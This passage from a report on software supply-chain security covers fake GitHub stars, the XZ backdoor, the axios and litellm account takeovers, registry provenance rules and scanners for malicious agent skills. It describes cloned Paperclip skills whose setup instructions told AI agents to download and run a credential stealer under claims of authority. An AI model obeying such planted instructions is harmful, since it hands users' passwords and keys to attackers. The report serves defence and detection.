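- In the low-activity pattern, an account stars a single repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never acts again. The detector counts these stars only if a repository has at least 50 of them.
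- In the lockstep pattern, a group of at least 50 accounts stars at least ten of the same repositories, and each repository receives at least 25 of the group's stars within 30 days.

A genuine user might open an account, star one project and lose interest, but dozens of unconnected users are much less likely to star the same ten projects at about the same times. Sellers of fake stars find this pattern hard to avoid because they reuse their accounts and promise quick delivery.

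The detector found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, of which 4.93 million matched the lockstep pattern. They were spread over 26,254 repositories, but some of those had probably not bought any, since fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only repositories that had more than 50 suspected fakes in at least one month, making up over half of that month's new stars, and where suspected fakes were over 10% of all stars. That left 18,617 repositories with 3.81 million suspected fake stars from about 301,000 accounts.

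He and colleagues tested how much the detector misses by running it on a known malware campaign. It found 688 of the campaign's 847 repositories (81%) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76%). False alarms were harder to measure, because nobody outside the operation can be sure that a given star is fake. The researchers instead checked which suspected repositories and accounts had since disappeared from GitHub. By January 2025, 90% of the suspected repositories were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%. This strongly suggests that most of the suspected repositories broke GitHub's rules, although it doesn't prove that each one bought stars.

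Fake stars never exceeded about 1% of the stars given in a month, but they were concentrated where they could mislead people. In July 2024, about one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected fake-star campaign. No study appears to have repeated the measurement for 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the July 2024 peak has passed.

The researchers also estimated whether fake stars attract real ones. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and about 0.04% fewer from then on. The promotional effect of fake stars thus lasted less than two months. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month, about five times as much as for fake stars. These are correlations, and a careless maintainer might both buy stars and neglect the project, which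 could explain the later decline.

Two months is a short time for a start-up seeking lasting attention, but it is long enough for malware. About 84% of the suspected repositories were active for less than ten days. Many had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that most were malware in disguise. One repository they examined had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes, and its code stole cryptocurrency. The estimate of the promotional effect is of little use for such repositories because it relies on several months of data from each repository.

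Bought stars don't prove that a repository contains malware either. In a random sample of 299 repositories still online, 31% were spam or phishing and another 15% were AI projects, a category that included research code and start-up products. Only 229 of the 18,617 repositories were linked to packages in registries such as npm and PyPI, and most of those packages had no other package depending on them. Fake stars seem to have attracted few lasting users in those registries. Agent skills may be more exposed to fake stars because people can install them directly from a repository.

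### Clean copies that turned malicious

An attacker can also gain genuine popularity by copying something useful. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how a GitHub user called karli-paperclip did this with skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The security researchers reconstructed these dates for July and August 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies Paperclip's code under the name getpaperclipai (the real owner is paperclipai) |
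| 5 July | The copied skills, still clean, show their first installs on Skills.sh |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the same repository |
| 11 July | The attacker adds malicious setup instructions to the skills, which are already on the marketplace's trending list |
| 2 August | Skills.sh and GitHub remove the skills after a warning from Zenity Labs |

In the new instructions, the attacker told agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and login keys. The attacker described their own copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and steered agents away from the genuine package. Another file in the collection described Skills.sh as the "source of truth" for skills. Like the tool descriptions in the experiments, these files contained claims of authority that the attacker had simply written.

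Skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the skills by the time it removed them. Li and colleagues attribute that number to a single skill, but Zenity Labs got it by adding up installs across a family of skills. The marketplace counts installs rather than users, and nobody knows how many people lost data. The trending list of 11 July showed six skills from the family. If every user had installed all six, 1.7 million installs would mean about 283,000 users, or fewer if some people installed them repeatedly.

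TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the attackers waited until the skills had a solid download count before adding the malicious code. But the dates from Zenity Labs suggest that most installs came after the code was added. On 11 July the six skills showed 46,600 installs. If that was a running total, it was about 3% of the eventual 1.7 million.

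Resetting a skill's install count whenever its files change would have erased the attacker's advantage for less than a day, because the family gained an average of about 75,000 installs a day after 11 July. New users saw a high count largely because other users were already installing the malicious version.

The attacker had much less success on PyPI. Other researchers detected a malicious package there within two hours of its release on 13 July, and another within an hour on 20 July. The malicious skills stayed on Skills.sh for 22 days. The publisher had no better reputation on one registry than on the other, so closer inspection of new uploads to PyPI is the most likely reason for the difference. The attacker may also have benefited from putting the attack in the skills' written instructions instead of in a visible program.

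### Two years of useful work

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. An attacker using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping to maintain it before adding a backdoor, a hidden way to run commands on other people's machines. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes the steps.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Tan sends a first, harmless change to the project's mailing list |
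| 7 February 2022 | Lasse Collin, the maintainer, accepts the first change recorded under Tan's authorship |
| 29 June 2022 | Collin writes that Tan is "practically a co-maintainer already" |
| 28 October 2022 | Tan joins the project's organisation on GitHub |
| 30 November 2022 | The project's documentation names both men as maintainers |
| 30 December 2022 | Tan adds changes directly to the code |
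| 18 March 2023 | Tan publishes a release for the first time |
| 24 February 2024 | Tan publishes version 5.6.0 with the backdoor |
| 9 March 2024 | Tan publishes version 5.6.1 with an updated backdoor |
| 29 March 2024 | Andres Freund reveals the backdoor publicly |

Much of Tan's work was real, and the early changes still look harmless. Between April and June 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens also helped the attack by repeatedly complaining about slow progress and urging Collin to hand over control. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby and that his health limited how much he could do. The complainants' email addresses have turned up nowhere else on the internet, so both people were probably invented. Their emails took less effort than real contributions and may have saved the attacker months of further work.

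The Intercept (2024) points out that, as co-maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone else's approval. The role was also beginning to lead to others. On 20 March 2024, nine days before the backdoor became public, Collin proposed listing himself and Tan as maintainers of the XZ code in the Linux kernel.

Freund discovered the attack through the software's behavior, not through anything in Tan's record. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that remote logins were using too much processing power and that a tool that checks how programs use memory was producing errors. With the backdoor installed, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of the normal 0.3. Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, traced the delay to XZ. By then the backdoor had been public for 34 days, but most of the Linux systems that had adopted it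 were pre-release versions.

Feross Aboukhadijeh, head of the security company Socket, told the security-news site Duo that the attack was so hard to catch because the person with legitimate authority to publish had carried it out. A check that the release came from an authorised maintainer would have passed, so it would not have caught the attack.

### Whether the cost deters attackers

Those who rely on reputation can reply that XZ is a rare exception, and that few attackers will work for two years to gain one project's trust. The argument is easy to put in numbers. An attacker who builds a record at a cost K, and then has a probability p of gaining G, profits only if

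p × G > K

Suppose the work on XZ cost $5,000 a month for 28 months, or $140,000 in total. With a one-in-ten chance of success, a successful attack would have to be worth more than $1.4 million to justify the expense. An intelligence service might pay $140,000 for that chance, but an ordinary password thief would not. Most of the ClawHavoc skills, for instance, installed a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). Their publishers needed only a week-old GitHub account.

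The $140,000 cost of building a good record deters attackers only before they start. Once the record exists, that money is spent, and an attacker will weigh the gain from betrayal only against what they could still earn by keeping their good name.

The fake-star data fit the argument fairly well. The accounts involved rarely reported bugs, proposed code changes or wrote comments, all of which take more effort than clicking a star. But about 15% of them had more varied activity, and some of these seemed to be filling artificial repositories to avoid detection. The search by He and colleagues covered only accounts that starred once and left or that acted in groups. A patient attacker who did neither would not appear in the data, so the data cannot show how rare such attackers are.

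The Paperclip clones support the argument more clearly. The attacker's first known public activity on GitHub came only three days before the skills recorded installs. An installer who required a year of useful releases would have refused the skills despite their high install count, but would also have refused every honest newcomer, which is the drawback Shapiro and others describe.

Requiring a long record deters attackers who won't put in the work to build one. Those who remain, as in the XZ case, are the ones with the most to gain, and a good record gives them more access than a stranger would get. Suppose 100 attackers would each cause $10,000 of damage, for a total of $1 million, and the requirement deters 99 of them. If the last one uses a trusted position to cause $500,000 of damage, the requirement has halved the total damage, but if that attacker causes $2 million, the total has doubled.

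A good record may also be getting easier to build. Tan's first contribution was a small file of editor settings, which a coding agent could write in seconds, and one operator could run many such agents at the same time. Nobody seems to have measured how much effort it takes to earn a maintainer's trust with agents. Some steps, such as waiting for a maintainer to grow tired, would still be slow, but an attacker can wait on many projects at once. According to TechRadar, Zenity Labs also found hundreds of package names that had been reserved but left empty, apparently for use in future attacks.

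A project can limit the damage by requiring a second person to approve every release, however good the publisher's record. Reading the source code would not have been enough to catch the XZ backdoor, because part of it was only in the release archive that Linux distributors downloaded and the rest was in files that looked like ordinary test data. The reviewer would have had to compare the archive with the repository line by line and ask what the unexplained files were for.

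## Do trust signals survive a stolen or reassigned name?

Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust that the XZ attack required. An attacker who steals an established publisher's account gets similar trust at once, along with someone else's genuine record. Kalu and colleagues left impersonation out of ARMS for this reason.

For this kind of attack, a strong record can be a slight warning sign, because attackers want accounts with many users. Suppose that 5% of honest releases and 50% of releases from stolen accounts belong to very popular packages. Popularity would then have a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of a stolen account. Obscure packages carry other risks, so this is no reason to prefer them, but installers need some way to notice when someone new is using a familiar account.

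### Two takeovers in March 2026

The JavaScript package axios, which programs use to send requests to websites, has over 300 million downloads a week, according to Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a security mailing list post, quotes lead maintainer Jason Saayman's description of the attack. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company, invited Saayman to a convincing Slack workspace and held a video meeting that several people seemed to attend. During the meeting, he saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, which gave the attackers control of the computer and access to his npm account.

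At 00:21 UTC on 31 March, the attackers published a malicious version of axios, 1.14.1. About 40 minutes later they published another, 0.30.4, for people still using an older series. Outsiders noticed the attack around 01:00, and npm removed both versions at 03:15.

The malicious code was in a separate package, plain-crypto-js, which the new versions of axios installed as a dependency. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026) explains that the code was designed to run after installation. The package had first appeared on npm only about 18 hours before the attack, so its record would have given installers a reason for caution. But someone installing axios would normally have looked only at axios's record.

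The attackers also used the stolen account to obstruct the response by deleting users' reports of the problem on GitHub. According to Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise*, a second maintainer had fewer permissions than the stolen account and could not revoke its access or stop the attackers from undoing fixes. That maintainer had to contact npm for help.

A week earlier, attackers had uploaded two malicious versions of litellm, a Python package for calling many companies' language models. The code searched users' machines for passwords, login keys and cloud credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers bypassed the project's usual release process and uploaded the versions directly to PyPI. They left the source code on GitHub untouched, so a reviewer who read only that code would have found nothing wrong.

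Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who lead the litellm project, believe that a compromised copy of the security scanner Trivy stole the project's publishing credentials. They explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that litellm's automated build process ran Trivy without specifying a version and made the credentials available to every step. A testing tool is itself a third-party component, and this one had access to credentials it did not need.

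LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and counts more than 119,000 downloads. Over 40 minutes, that would be almost 3,000 downloads a minute. The package normally has 15 to 20 million downloads a week, or about 1,500 to 2,000 a minute, so PyPI's longer figure is more plausible.

PyPI also estimates that 40% to 50% of litellm installations took whatever version was newest. Users who had locked their installation to an older version were safe, as were those who ran the project's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software with locked dependencies.

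### Looking for signs of a takeover

Registries publish some evidence of how each release reached them. With trusted publishing, a project authorises an automated workflow in its source repository to publish releases. The workflow authenticates with a short-lived credential, so the project need not store a long-lived password. A release can also carry provenance, a signed record of which source repository and build process produced it. An attacker who uploads files with a stolen password usually bypasses the workflow, so the malicious release may lack evidence that earlier releases had.

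In November 2025, pnpm, a tool that installs npm packages, introduced an optional rule based on this difference. The rule ranks a trusted publisher above provenance, and provenance above no evidence. It blocks any release that ranks below an earlier release of the same package.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested this rule and several alternatives on 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen accounts or credentials. The incidents produced 41 malicious releases of 15 packages, from eslint-scope in 2018 to axios in 2026. The registries had deleted those releases, so Santos-Grueiro reconstructed their details from advisories and postmortems and inserted them into the packages' histories.

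The simplest check flags a new version of a package if the account publishing it has never released that package before. It missed all 21 malicious npm releases whose publisher Santos-Grueiro could identify (10 of them by inference), because the attackers had used accounts that already published those packages.

The axios attackers changed the email address on the stolen account. A check that also compared addresses would have caught both malicious versions, but it raised 17 more alerts across the packages that Santos-Grueiro sampled. Attackers could also defeat it by leaving the address unchanged.

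The pnpm rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. Its success depended entirely on what the package had published before.

| Strongest evidence on earlier releases | Incidents | Malicious releases | Flagged by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 24 | 0 |
| Provenance, or PyPI's equivalent | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| Trusted publisher | 1 (axios) | 2 | 2 |

The split is this clean partly because the reconstruction treats every malicious release as having no evidence. In two of the five flagged incidents, Santos-Grueiro inferred the lack of evidence from other facts. Most of the attacks also happened before pnpm introduced its rule, when attackers had less reason to supply evidence.

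Attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule. For 13 of them, attackers would have needed only provenance from a repository they controlled, because pnpm checks that provenance exists but not which repository it names. For the other two, the axios releases, the attackers held the maintainer's account and could have replaced the project's trusted publisher with their own. If attackers had taken these steps, the rule would have flagged only 2 of the 41 releases.

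Most attacked packages also have no earlier evidence to compare with. Santos-Grueiro searched npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 1,654 established packages that had received malicious versions. Only 289 of them (17.5%) had provenance or a trusted publisher on an earlier release. Two large campaigns accounted for about half of those 289, and without them the share falls to 9.3%. The 95% interval is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%, because one campaign can hit many packages. The rule would have flagged at most 12% of the 4,229 malicious versions.

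In Santos-Grueiro's samples of regularly updated npm packages, provenance was more common than in attacked packages, at 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. This comparison cannot show whether provenance predicts which accounts attackers will steal, because the interval for attacked packages includes 25.9% and some of the attacks date from 2023, when provenance was still new on npm.

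### Honest releases that look like takeovers

The rule also blocks legitimate software. In September 2026, Santos-Grueiro switched it on and tried to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages. It blocked 16 of the installations (1.6%). Among 997 recently updated packages, it blocked 76 (7.6%). In most cases, the refused release was a dependency of the requested package.

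Ten backports caused 53 of the 92 failures. A backport is a fix for an older series of a package, released after a newer series has come out. Three of the ten backports fixed published security flaws.

One of the three was version 6.3.1 of semver, a package that programs use to compare version numbers. The package has about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023, the project fixed a flaw that could let specially written text overload a program, and released the fix as version 7.5.2 with provenance. The next month, a maintainer applied the fix to the older 6.x series and published 6.3.1 by hand, without provenance. The rule treats 6.3.1 as a possible takeover because the earlier 7.x release had stronger evidence.

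Semver 6.3.1 caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had enabled the rule, and 994 of them exempted this release.

A rule that compares releases only within the same series would accept semver 6.3.1, but it would also accept the malicious axios 0.30.4, because the maintainers had published the genuine 0.30.3 from the same account, also without provenance. Across all the incidents, this looser rule flagged 14 malicious releases instead of 17.

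Exceptions can have the same effect. The pnpm rule blocks the genuine axios 0.30.3, and a user who responded by exempting all versions of axios would also have let in 0.30.4. Santos-Grueiro recommends exempting only the exact version someone has reviewed, but 290 repositories exempted whole packages.

Maintainers can avoid the problem by sending backports through their usual workflow. In April 2026, the maintainers of the uuid package fixed a security flaw in three older release series. They published one of the fixes by hand, and pnpm blocked only that one. Five days later they released it again through the workflow, and pnpm accepted it.

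Santos-Grueiro's figures allow a rough estimate of what a block is worth as evidence. The rule flagged at most 12% of malicious versions in the advisory search, and 83 of 18,225 stable npm releases in the sampled histories (0.46%). If those 83 were all honest, the likelihood ratio is

12% ÷ 0.46% ≈ 26

If 1 update in 1,000 were malicious, a block would raise the chance that a release is malicious from 0.1% to about 2.6%, while a pass would lower it only to about 0.09%. A single package produced 66 of the 83 blocks, so the ratio is very uncertain. Still, a block is a good reason to look more closely at a release, and a pass offers almost no reassurance.

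### Malicious releases with valid provenance

Provenance shows where a release came from but not whether the maintainers approved its contents. On 1 June 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of more than 30 npm packages from the software company Red Hat. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the attacker used a maintainer's stolen account to add a fake release workflow to temporary branches (side copies of a project's code). The workflow obtained valid credentials and published the packages.

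The malicious packages had valid provenance, and npm accepted them as coming from a trusted publisher. The protections on the project's main branch did not help because the attacker never touched that branch. In the advisory search, Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers, and the pnpm rule flagged none of them.

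Trusted publishing removes the need for long-lived passwords like those stolen from litellm, which has since adopted it. However, a project may have to block publishing with such passwords separately. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) says that once a project sets up trusted publishing, npm will accept releases only from the authorised workflow. Yet the axios attackers published from Saayman's account even though earlier axios releases had come through a trusted publisher.

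Projects can also set npm to refuse uploads that use access tokens, the long-lived passwords that programs use to publish. According to Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, this setting would have stopped the 20 malicious releases for which attackers had only a stolen token, but none of the 21 that they published from a stolen account.

Another safeguard is staged publishing, in which a release waits until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, this is the default for trusted publishers set up since 3 September 2026. A hijacked workflow could submit a malicious release but could not publish it without that approval. The protection is weaker if the attacker also controls the device used to approve releases.

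### Waiting before installing

A cooldown, the waiting period for new releases, needs no evidence about the publisher. In Santos-Grueiro's 12 incidents, the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have excluded 36 of the 41 malicious releases, more than twice as many as the pnpm rule flagged. A seven-day wait would have excluded 40, and the removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

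This only works if the wait is strict. Recent versions of pnpm wait one day by default, but they will install a newer release if no older one meets the request. Users can remove that exception by setting the waiting period themselves.

The pnpm rule flagged all five releases that might still have been available after a one-day wait. Together, the rule and a one-day wait would therefore have excluded all 41 releases, provided the attackers did not add evidence to get around the rule.

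These incidents may make waiting look better than it is, because Santos-Grueiro could include only attacks that somebody had discovered and documented. The result is less favourable for the larger collection of 4,229 malicious npm versions, of which 76% had an advisory in GitHub's database within a day, 83% within a week and 90% within 30 days. Since advisories often appear after a registry has removed the release, waiting for those periods might have kept out somewhat more of the malicious versions than these percentages.

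The malicious Paperclip skills stayed on Skills.sh for 22 days, and the XZ backdoor was publicly available for 34, so a one-week wait would not have protected their users. The right waiting period depends on how quickly people find malware in a particular registry, and a period that suits npm may be too short for agent skills.

Waiting also relies on other people to detect the attack. In the litellm case, the company FutureSearch was the first to tell PyPI. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the project owner's account closed the public report as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. PyPI received 13 reports through its malware-reporting feature, the first 79 minutes after the upload.

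If every user waited a day, some of those early reports might not arrive until the second day. Suppose researchers who scan new uploads find 60% of attacks within a day, and the other 40% are discovered only after users install them. A universal one-day wait would then stop the 60% and only delay the rest. Santos-Grueiro's replay uses removal times from a period when many users installed new versions immediately, so it cannot show what would happen if everyone waited.

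The other drawback is that users receive security fixes late. Suppose 1 update in 1,000 is malicious and would cost the user $10,000. Suppose also that 1 in 50 fixes a serious flaw, and that each day without the fix brings a 1% chance of a $10,000 attack. The table applies the results from the 41 releases to these invented figures.

| Waiting period | Average loss avoided per update | Average loss added per update by late fixes |
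|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.001 × 36/41 × $10,000 = $8.78 | 0.02 × 1% × $10,000 = $2.00 |
| Seven days | 0.001 × 40/41 × $10,000 = $9.76 | 0.02 × 7% × $10,000 = $14.00 |

Under these assumptions, a one-day wait is worthwhile, but a seven-day wait does more harm than good, because most of the benefit comes in the first day while the harm from a missing fix keeps growing.

Installers that wait before accepting new releases can let security fixes through early. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates to developers, do this by default. The exception should depend on an advisory from someone other than the publisher. Otherwise, an attacker with a stolen account could skip the wait by calling a malicious release an urgent fix.

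### Names that change hands

An attacker may not need to steal a name if the registry lets people claim abandoned ones. Programs usually fetch a component by name, so whoever claims the name also gains its existing users.

On Hugging Face, a model's address combines the publisher's name and the model's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, a Unit 42 report, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that after a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that still requested the original model would receive the replacement.

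When a publisher deletes its account, users see an error because the model is gone. The danger is harder to notice when a company transfers its models to a new owner before deleting its account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs keep working and their developers have no reason to update the address. If an attacker then registers the old name, the redirection stops and the programs receive the attacker's model.

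Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Vertex AI, Google's service for running models. Vertex AI still offered several models whose publishers had deleted their Hugging Face accounts, and marked them with a green tick to show Google had verified that they would run. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded their own model under the old address. When Vertex AI ran the model, hidden code gave them access to the isolated environment hosting it. They did the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

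Google based its tick on a test but attached it to a name instead of the exact files it had tested. After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began daily scans for models whose publishers no longer exist, and it now blocks their use on Vertex AI. The researchers also found reusable names in the code of thousands of open-source projects, which Google's scans do not protect.

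Agent skills have a similar weakness. ClawHub stores the skills it lists, but Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory point to repositories on GitHub. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that an attacker could take over, affecting 121 listed skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations. These skills are a tiny share of those in the study, but an attacker who claimed one of the repositories could change what users get from an existing marketplace listing.

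Trusted publishing on npm was also vulnerable to reassigned names. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the security company Bloom found npm recognised a project's authorised repository by its name, not its permanent identification number. If the project gave up the name, a new owner could potentially publish releases as the trusted publisher. Bloom counted more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads in total. Adebayo reports that GitHub, which runs npm, released a fix on 2 October 2026.

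In its 2025 announcement, GitHub told maintainers to identify a trusted publisher by account name, repository and workflow file, which supports the account of how the flaw worked. BoostSecurity Labs' *Sleeper Squats* also reports that in 2026 GitHub began adding permanent numbers for the owner and repository to its workflow credentials, so that the new owner of a recycled name could not obtain the old owner's credentials. The number of vulnerable packages and the date of the fix come from Adebayo's article, which relies on Bloom's figures and appeared in the contributed section of the news site The Next Web.

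Registries could prevent most of these attacks by never reissuing a name, or by tying trust to a permanent number. Installers who check a component's hash would also notice that a new owner had replaced the files, but they can't use the old hash to check a new version. They have to find out whether the name still belongs to the same publisher, or test the new files.

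## Do tests reveal behaviour that a component hides?

Testing the new files protects an installer only if the test brings out the harm. A harmful component can pass for three reasons:

- The test checks only the advertised job, as capability tests do.
- The harm appears only under conditions that the test does not create, such as a certain date, user or request.
- The content changes after the test, because the publisher releases an update or because the component fetches something from the internet each time it runs.

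Security tests check for behaviour outside a component's advertised job, but behaviour that depends on hidden conditions or appears after a later change is harder to detect. Such conditions and changes also undermine the rule of three, which assumes that test runs resemble real use.

### What ClawHub's scanners look for

ClawHub runs several security scanners on each skill, and their results often conflict. Xiong and Zhang compared three of them on the 61,990 listings for which all three gave a clear result. Of these listings, 24,148 had a flag from at least one scanner, but only 446 had flags from all three.

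Much of the conflict arises because the scanners inspect different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related set of three scanners that ClawHub was using in May 2026.

| Scanner | What it inspects | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and web addresses, which about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services check against known threats | Harmful instructions in ordinary English |
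| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code, such as exposed passwords or risky commands | Harm that matches none of its patterns |
| SkillSpector, made by the chip company NVIDIA | Whether the instructions and declared capabilities would give an agent risky powers | Malware inside bundled files |

Only about 10% of the 67,453 skills in this dataset included code files, so antivirus engines had little to scan in the rest. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's overall audit judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. However, SkillSpector flagged 75% of the 25,504 skills that the audit judged merely suspicious.

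These matches don't prove that either scanner was right. A language model produces the audit's verdict after receiving the scanners' findings, so those findings can influence the verdict they are later compared with. Also, all the researchers work for OpenClaw or NVIDIA.

If SkillSpector flags a skill that VirusTotal clears, the skill may contain a harmful instruction that antivirus engines can't recognise, or it may be a legitimate skill that needs broad access. Someone has to assess the skill separately to find out which scanner is right.

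Xiong and Zhang's two annotators made such judgements. In the earlier example, these gave a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 for a flag from ClawHub's language-model scanner. The table adds the other two scanners and the value of a clean result.

| Scanner | Flagged, among skills that needed review | Flagged, among other skills | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
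| Language model | 61.1% | 18.7% | 3.3 | 0.48 |
| Static analysis | 21.7% | 4.6% | 4.7 | 0.82 |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% | 1.6 | 0.89 |

A clean result from VirusTotal lowers the odds of a problem by only 11%, and one from static analysis by 18%. Among skills that none of the three flagged, the annotators thought 24% needed review. Needing review is a somewhat unfair standard for VirusTotal, which looks for malware, because a skill can need review without containing any. The figures come from only 276 skills, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

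### How well malware detectors do

Researchers have more experience with malicious software packages, and the detectors for them perform better. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious npm packages and 7,288 popular harmless ones. The table shows recall (the share of malware caught) and precision (the share of warnings that were correct) for five of the detectors.

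| Tool | How it decides | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with reports of known malware | 93.8% | 98.2% |
| GuardDog | Rules look for risky patterns and trace sensitive data to the network | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| Packj, without running the package | It flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| GENIE | It demands strong evidence, such as several kinds of system data going to one server | 46.1% | 99.8% |
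| SocketAI | A language model judges the code without outside reports | 44.4% | 98.2% |

The tools differ so much because legitimate and malicious packages use the same functions. A program may run a system command to build software or to give an attacker control of the machine. Packj flags any use of such a function, so it catches nearly all the malware but also flags thousands of harmless packages. GENIE flags only clearer signs of theft and misses more than half the attacks.

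IntelGuard and SocketAI both used GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model, so the gap between them comes from how they used it. SocketAI told the model to challenge its own earlier findings, which led it to withdraw correct warnings. (The researchers rebuilt SocketAI from its published description, so the commercial product may do better.)

IntelGuard's precision would be much lower in a real registry, because almost half the packages in this comparison were malicious. If 0.17% of new npm releases are malicious, the share that Montaruli and colleagues found on PyPI, IntelGuard would catch about 160 of the 170 malicious packages in 100,000 releases. It raised false alarms on 108 of the 7,288 harmless packages in the comparison, or 1.5%. At that rate, it would also raise about 1,480 false alarms in the 100,000 releases, so only about one warning in ten would be correct. The true share may be higher,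 because popular packages tend to be large and cause more false alarms than ordinary ones.

Combining two tools helps only if the second finds malware that the first misses and adds few false alarms. Combining IntelGuard with a tool called MalPacDetector, so that a package was flagged if either tool flagged it, raised recall to 97.2%, with precision of 96.8%. Adding Packj to GuardDog in the same way cut precision from 97% to about 50%.

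The test was also fairly easy for these tools, because Guo and colleagues found no attempt at evasion in 80.3% of the malicious packages. They suggest that attackers don't bother because npm does not require a scan before publication. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the tools detect careless attackers than determined ones. They may also favour GuardDog, because experts confirmed the malware by examining the parts of each package that GuardDog or another tool, OSSGadget, had highlighted. The experts may therefore have been less likely to confirm attacks that both tools missed.

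Some detectors lost much of their accuracy on newer malware. One detector trained on statistical features of code caught 87.2% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39.5% of those from 2023. Attackers had begun writing shorter and plainer code, rather than more sophisticated code, which was harder for the detector to distinguish from legitimate code.

Detectors for agent skills have a similar problem with unfamiliar material. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined public collections into a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills, then trained simple detectors on some of the skills and tested them on others. When the training and test skills came from the same collections, the best detector wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless ones. When the test skills came from collections not used in training, it wrongly flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones, though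 it still caught 95.6% of the malicious ones.

Three existing scanners did no better on the unfamiliar collections. Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. SkillSpector, with its language model switched off, caught none. SkillFortify caught 25.3% but flagged 49.9% of the harmless skills, so in this test its warning was a slight sign that a skill was harmless. However, all the detectors scanned only each skill's main instructions, so they could not find malware in its other files.

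### Running skills to see what they do

A sandbox run avoids some of these problems because a component that steals data has to read it and send it somewhere, however innocent the files look. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) built SkillDetonate, which has an agent use a skill in isolation and tracks what happens to sensitive data.

When the agent opens a protected file, such as one containing login keys, SkillDetonate gives it a harmless marker instead of the contents. It raises an alarm if the marker, or data derived from it, is about to go to an unapproved server. It also raises an alarm if the skill changes files outside permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source. The agent must also follow any new instructions the skill creates during the run.

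SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of attacks in a synthetic collection, with false alarms on 2.0% of harmless skills. On 622 real malicious skills, it caught 87.3%. These are averages over the original skills and two sets of copies that the researchers had disguised without changing their behaviour. SkillDetonate's detection rate on the real skills varied only from 83.8% to 90.5% across the three sets. Cisco's scanner, which reads files without running them, caught 98.6% of the originals but only about 10% of the disguised copies.

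Using markers to follow the data also reduced false alarms. When the researchers switched off the markers and judged skills only by their final actions, false alarms rose from 2% to 16%, because many legitimate skills read sensitive files or use the network.

The results on real skills leave out 81 of the original 703 because their attacks would not work in the researchers' sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, its detection rate would have been about 77%.

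The false-alarm rate is even less certain. It is based on three false alarms in 150 runs on synthetic skills, so the true rate for such skills could be nearly 6%. Ji and colleagues did not measure the rate on real harmless skills. In the earlier example where 1% of components were malicious, raising the false-alarm rate from 2% to 6% would cut the chance that a flagged component is malicious from 31% to 13%.

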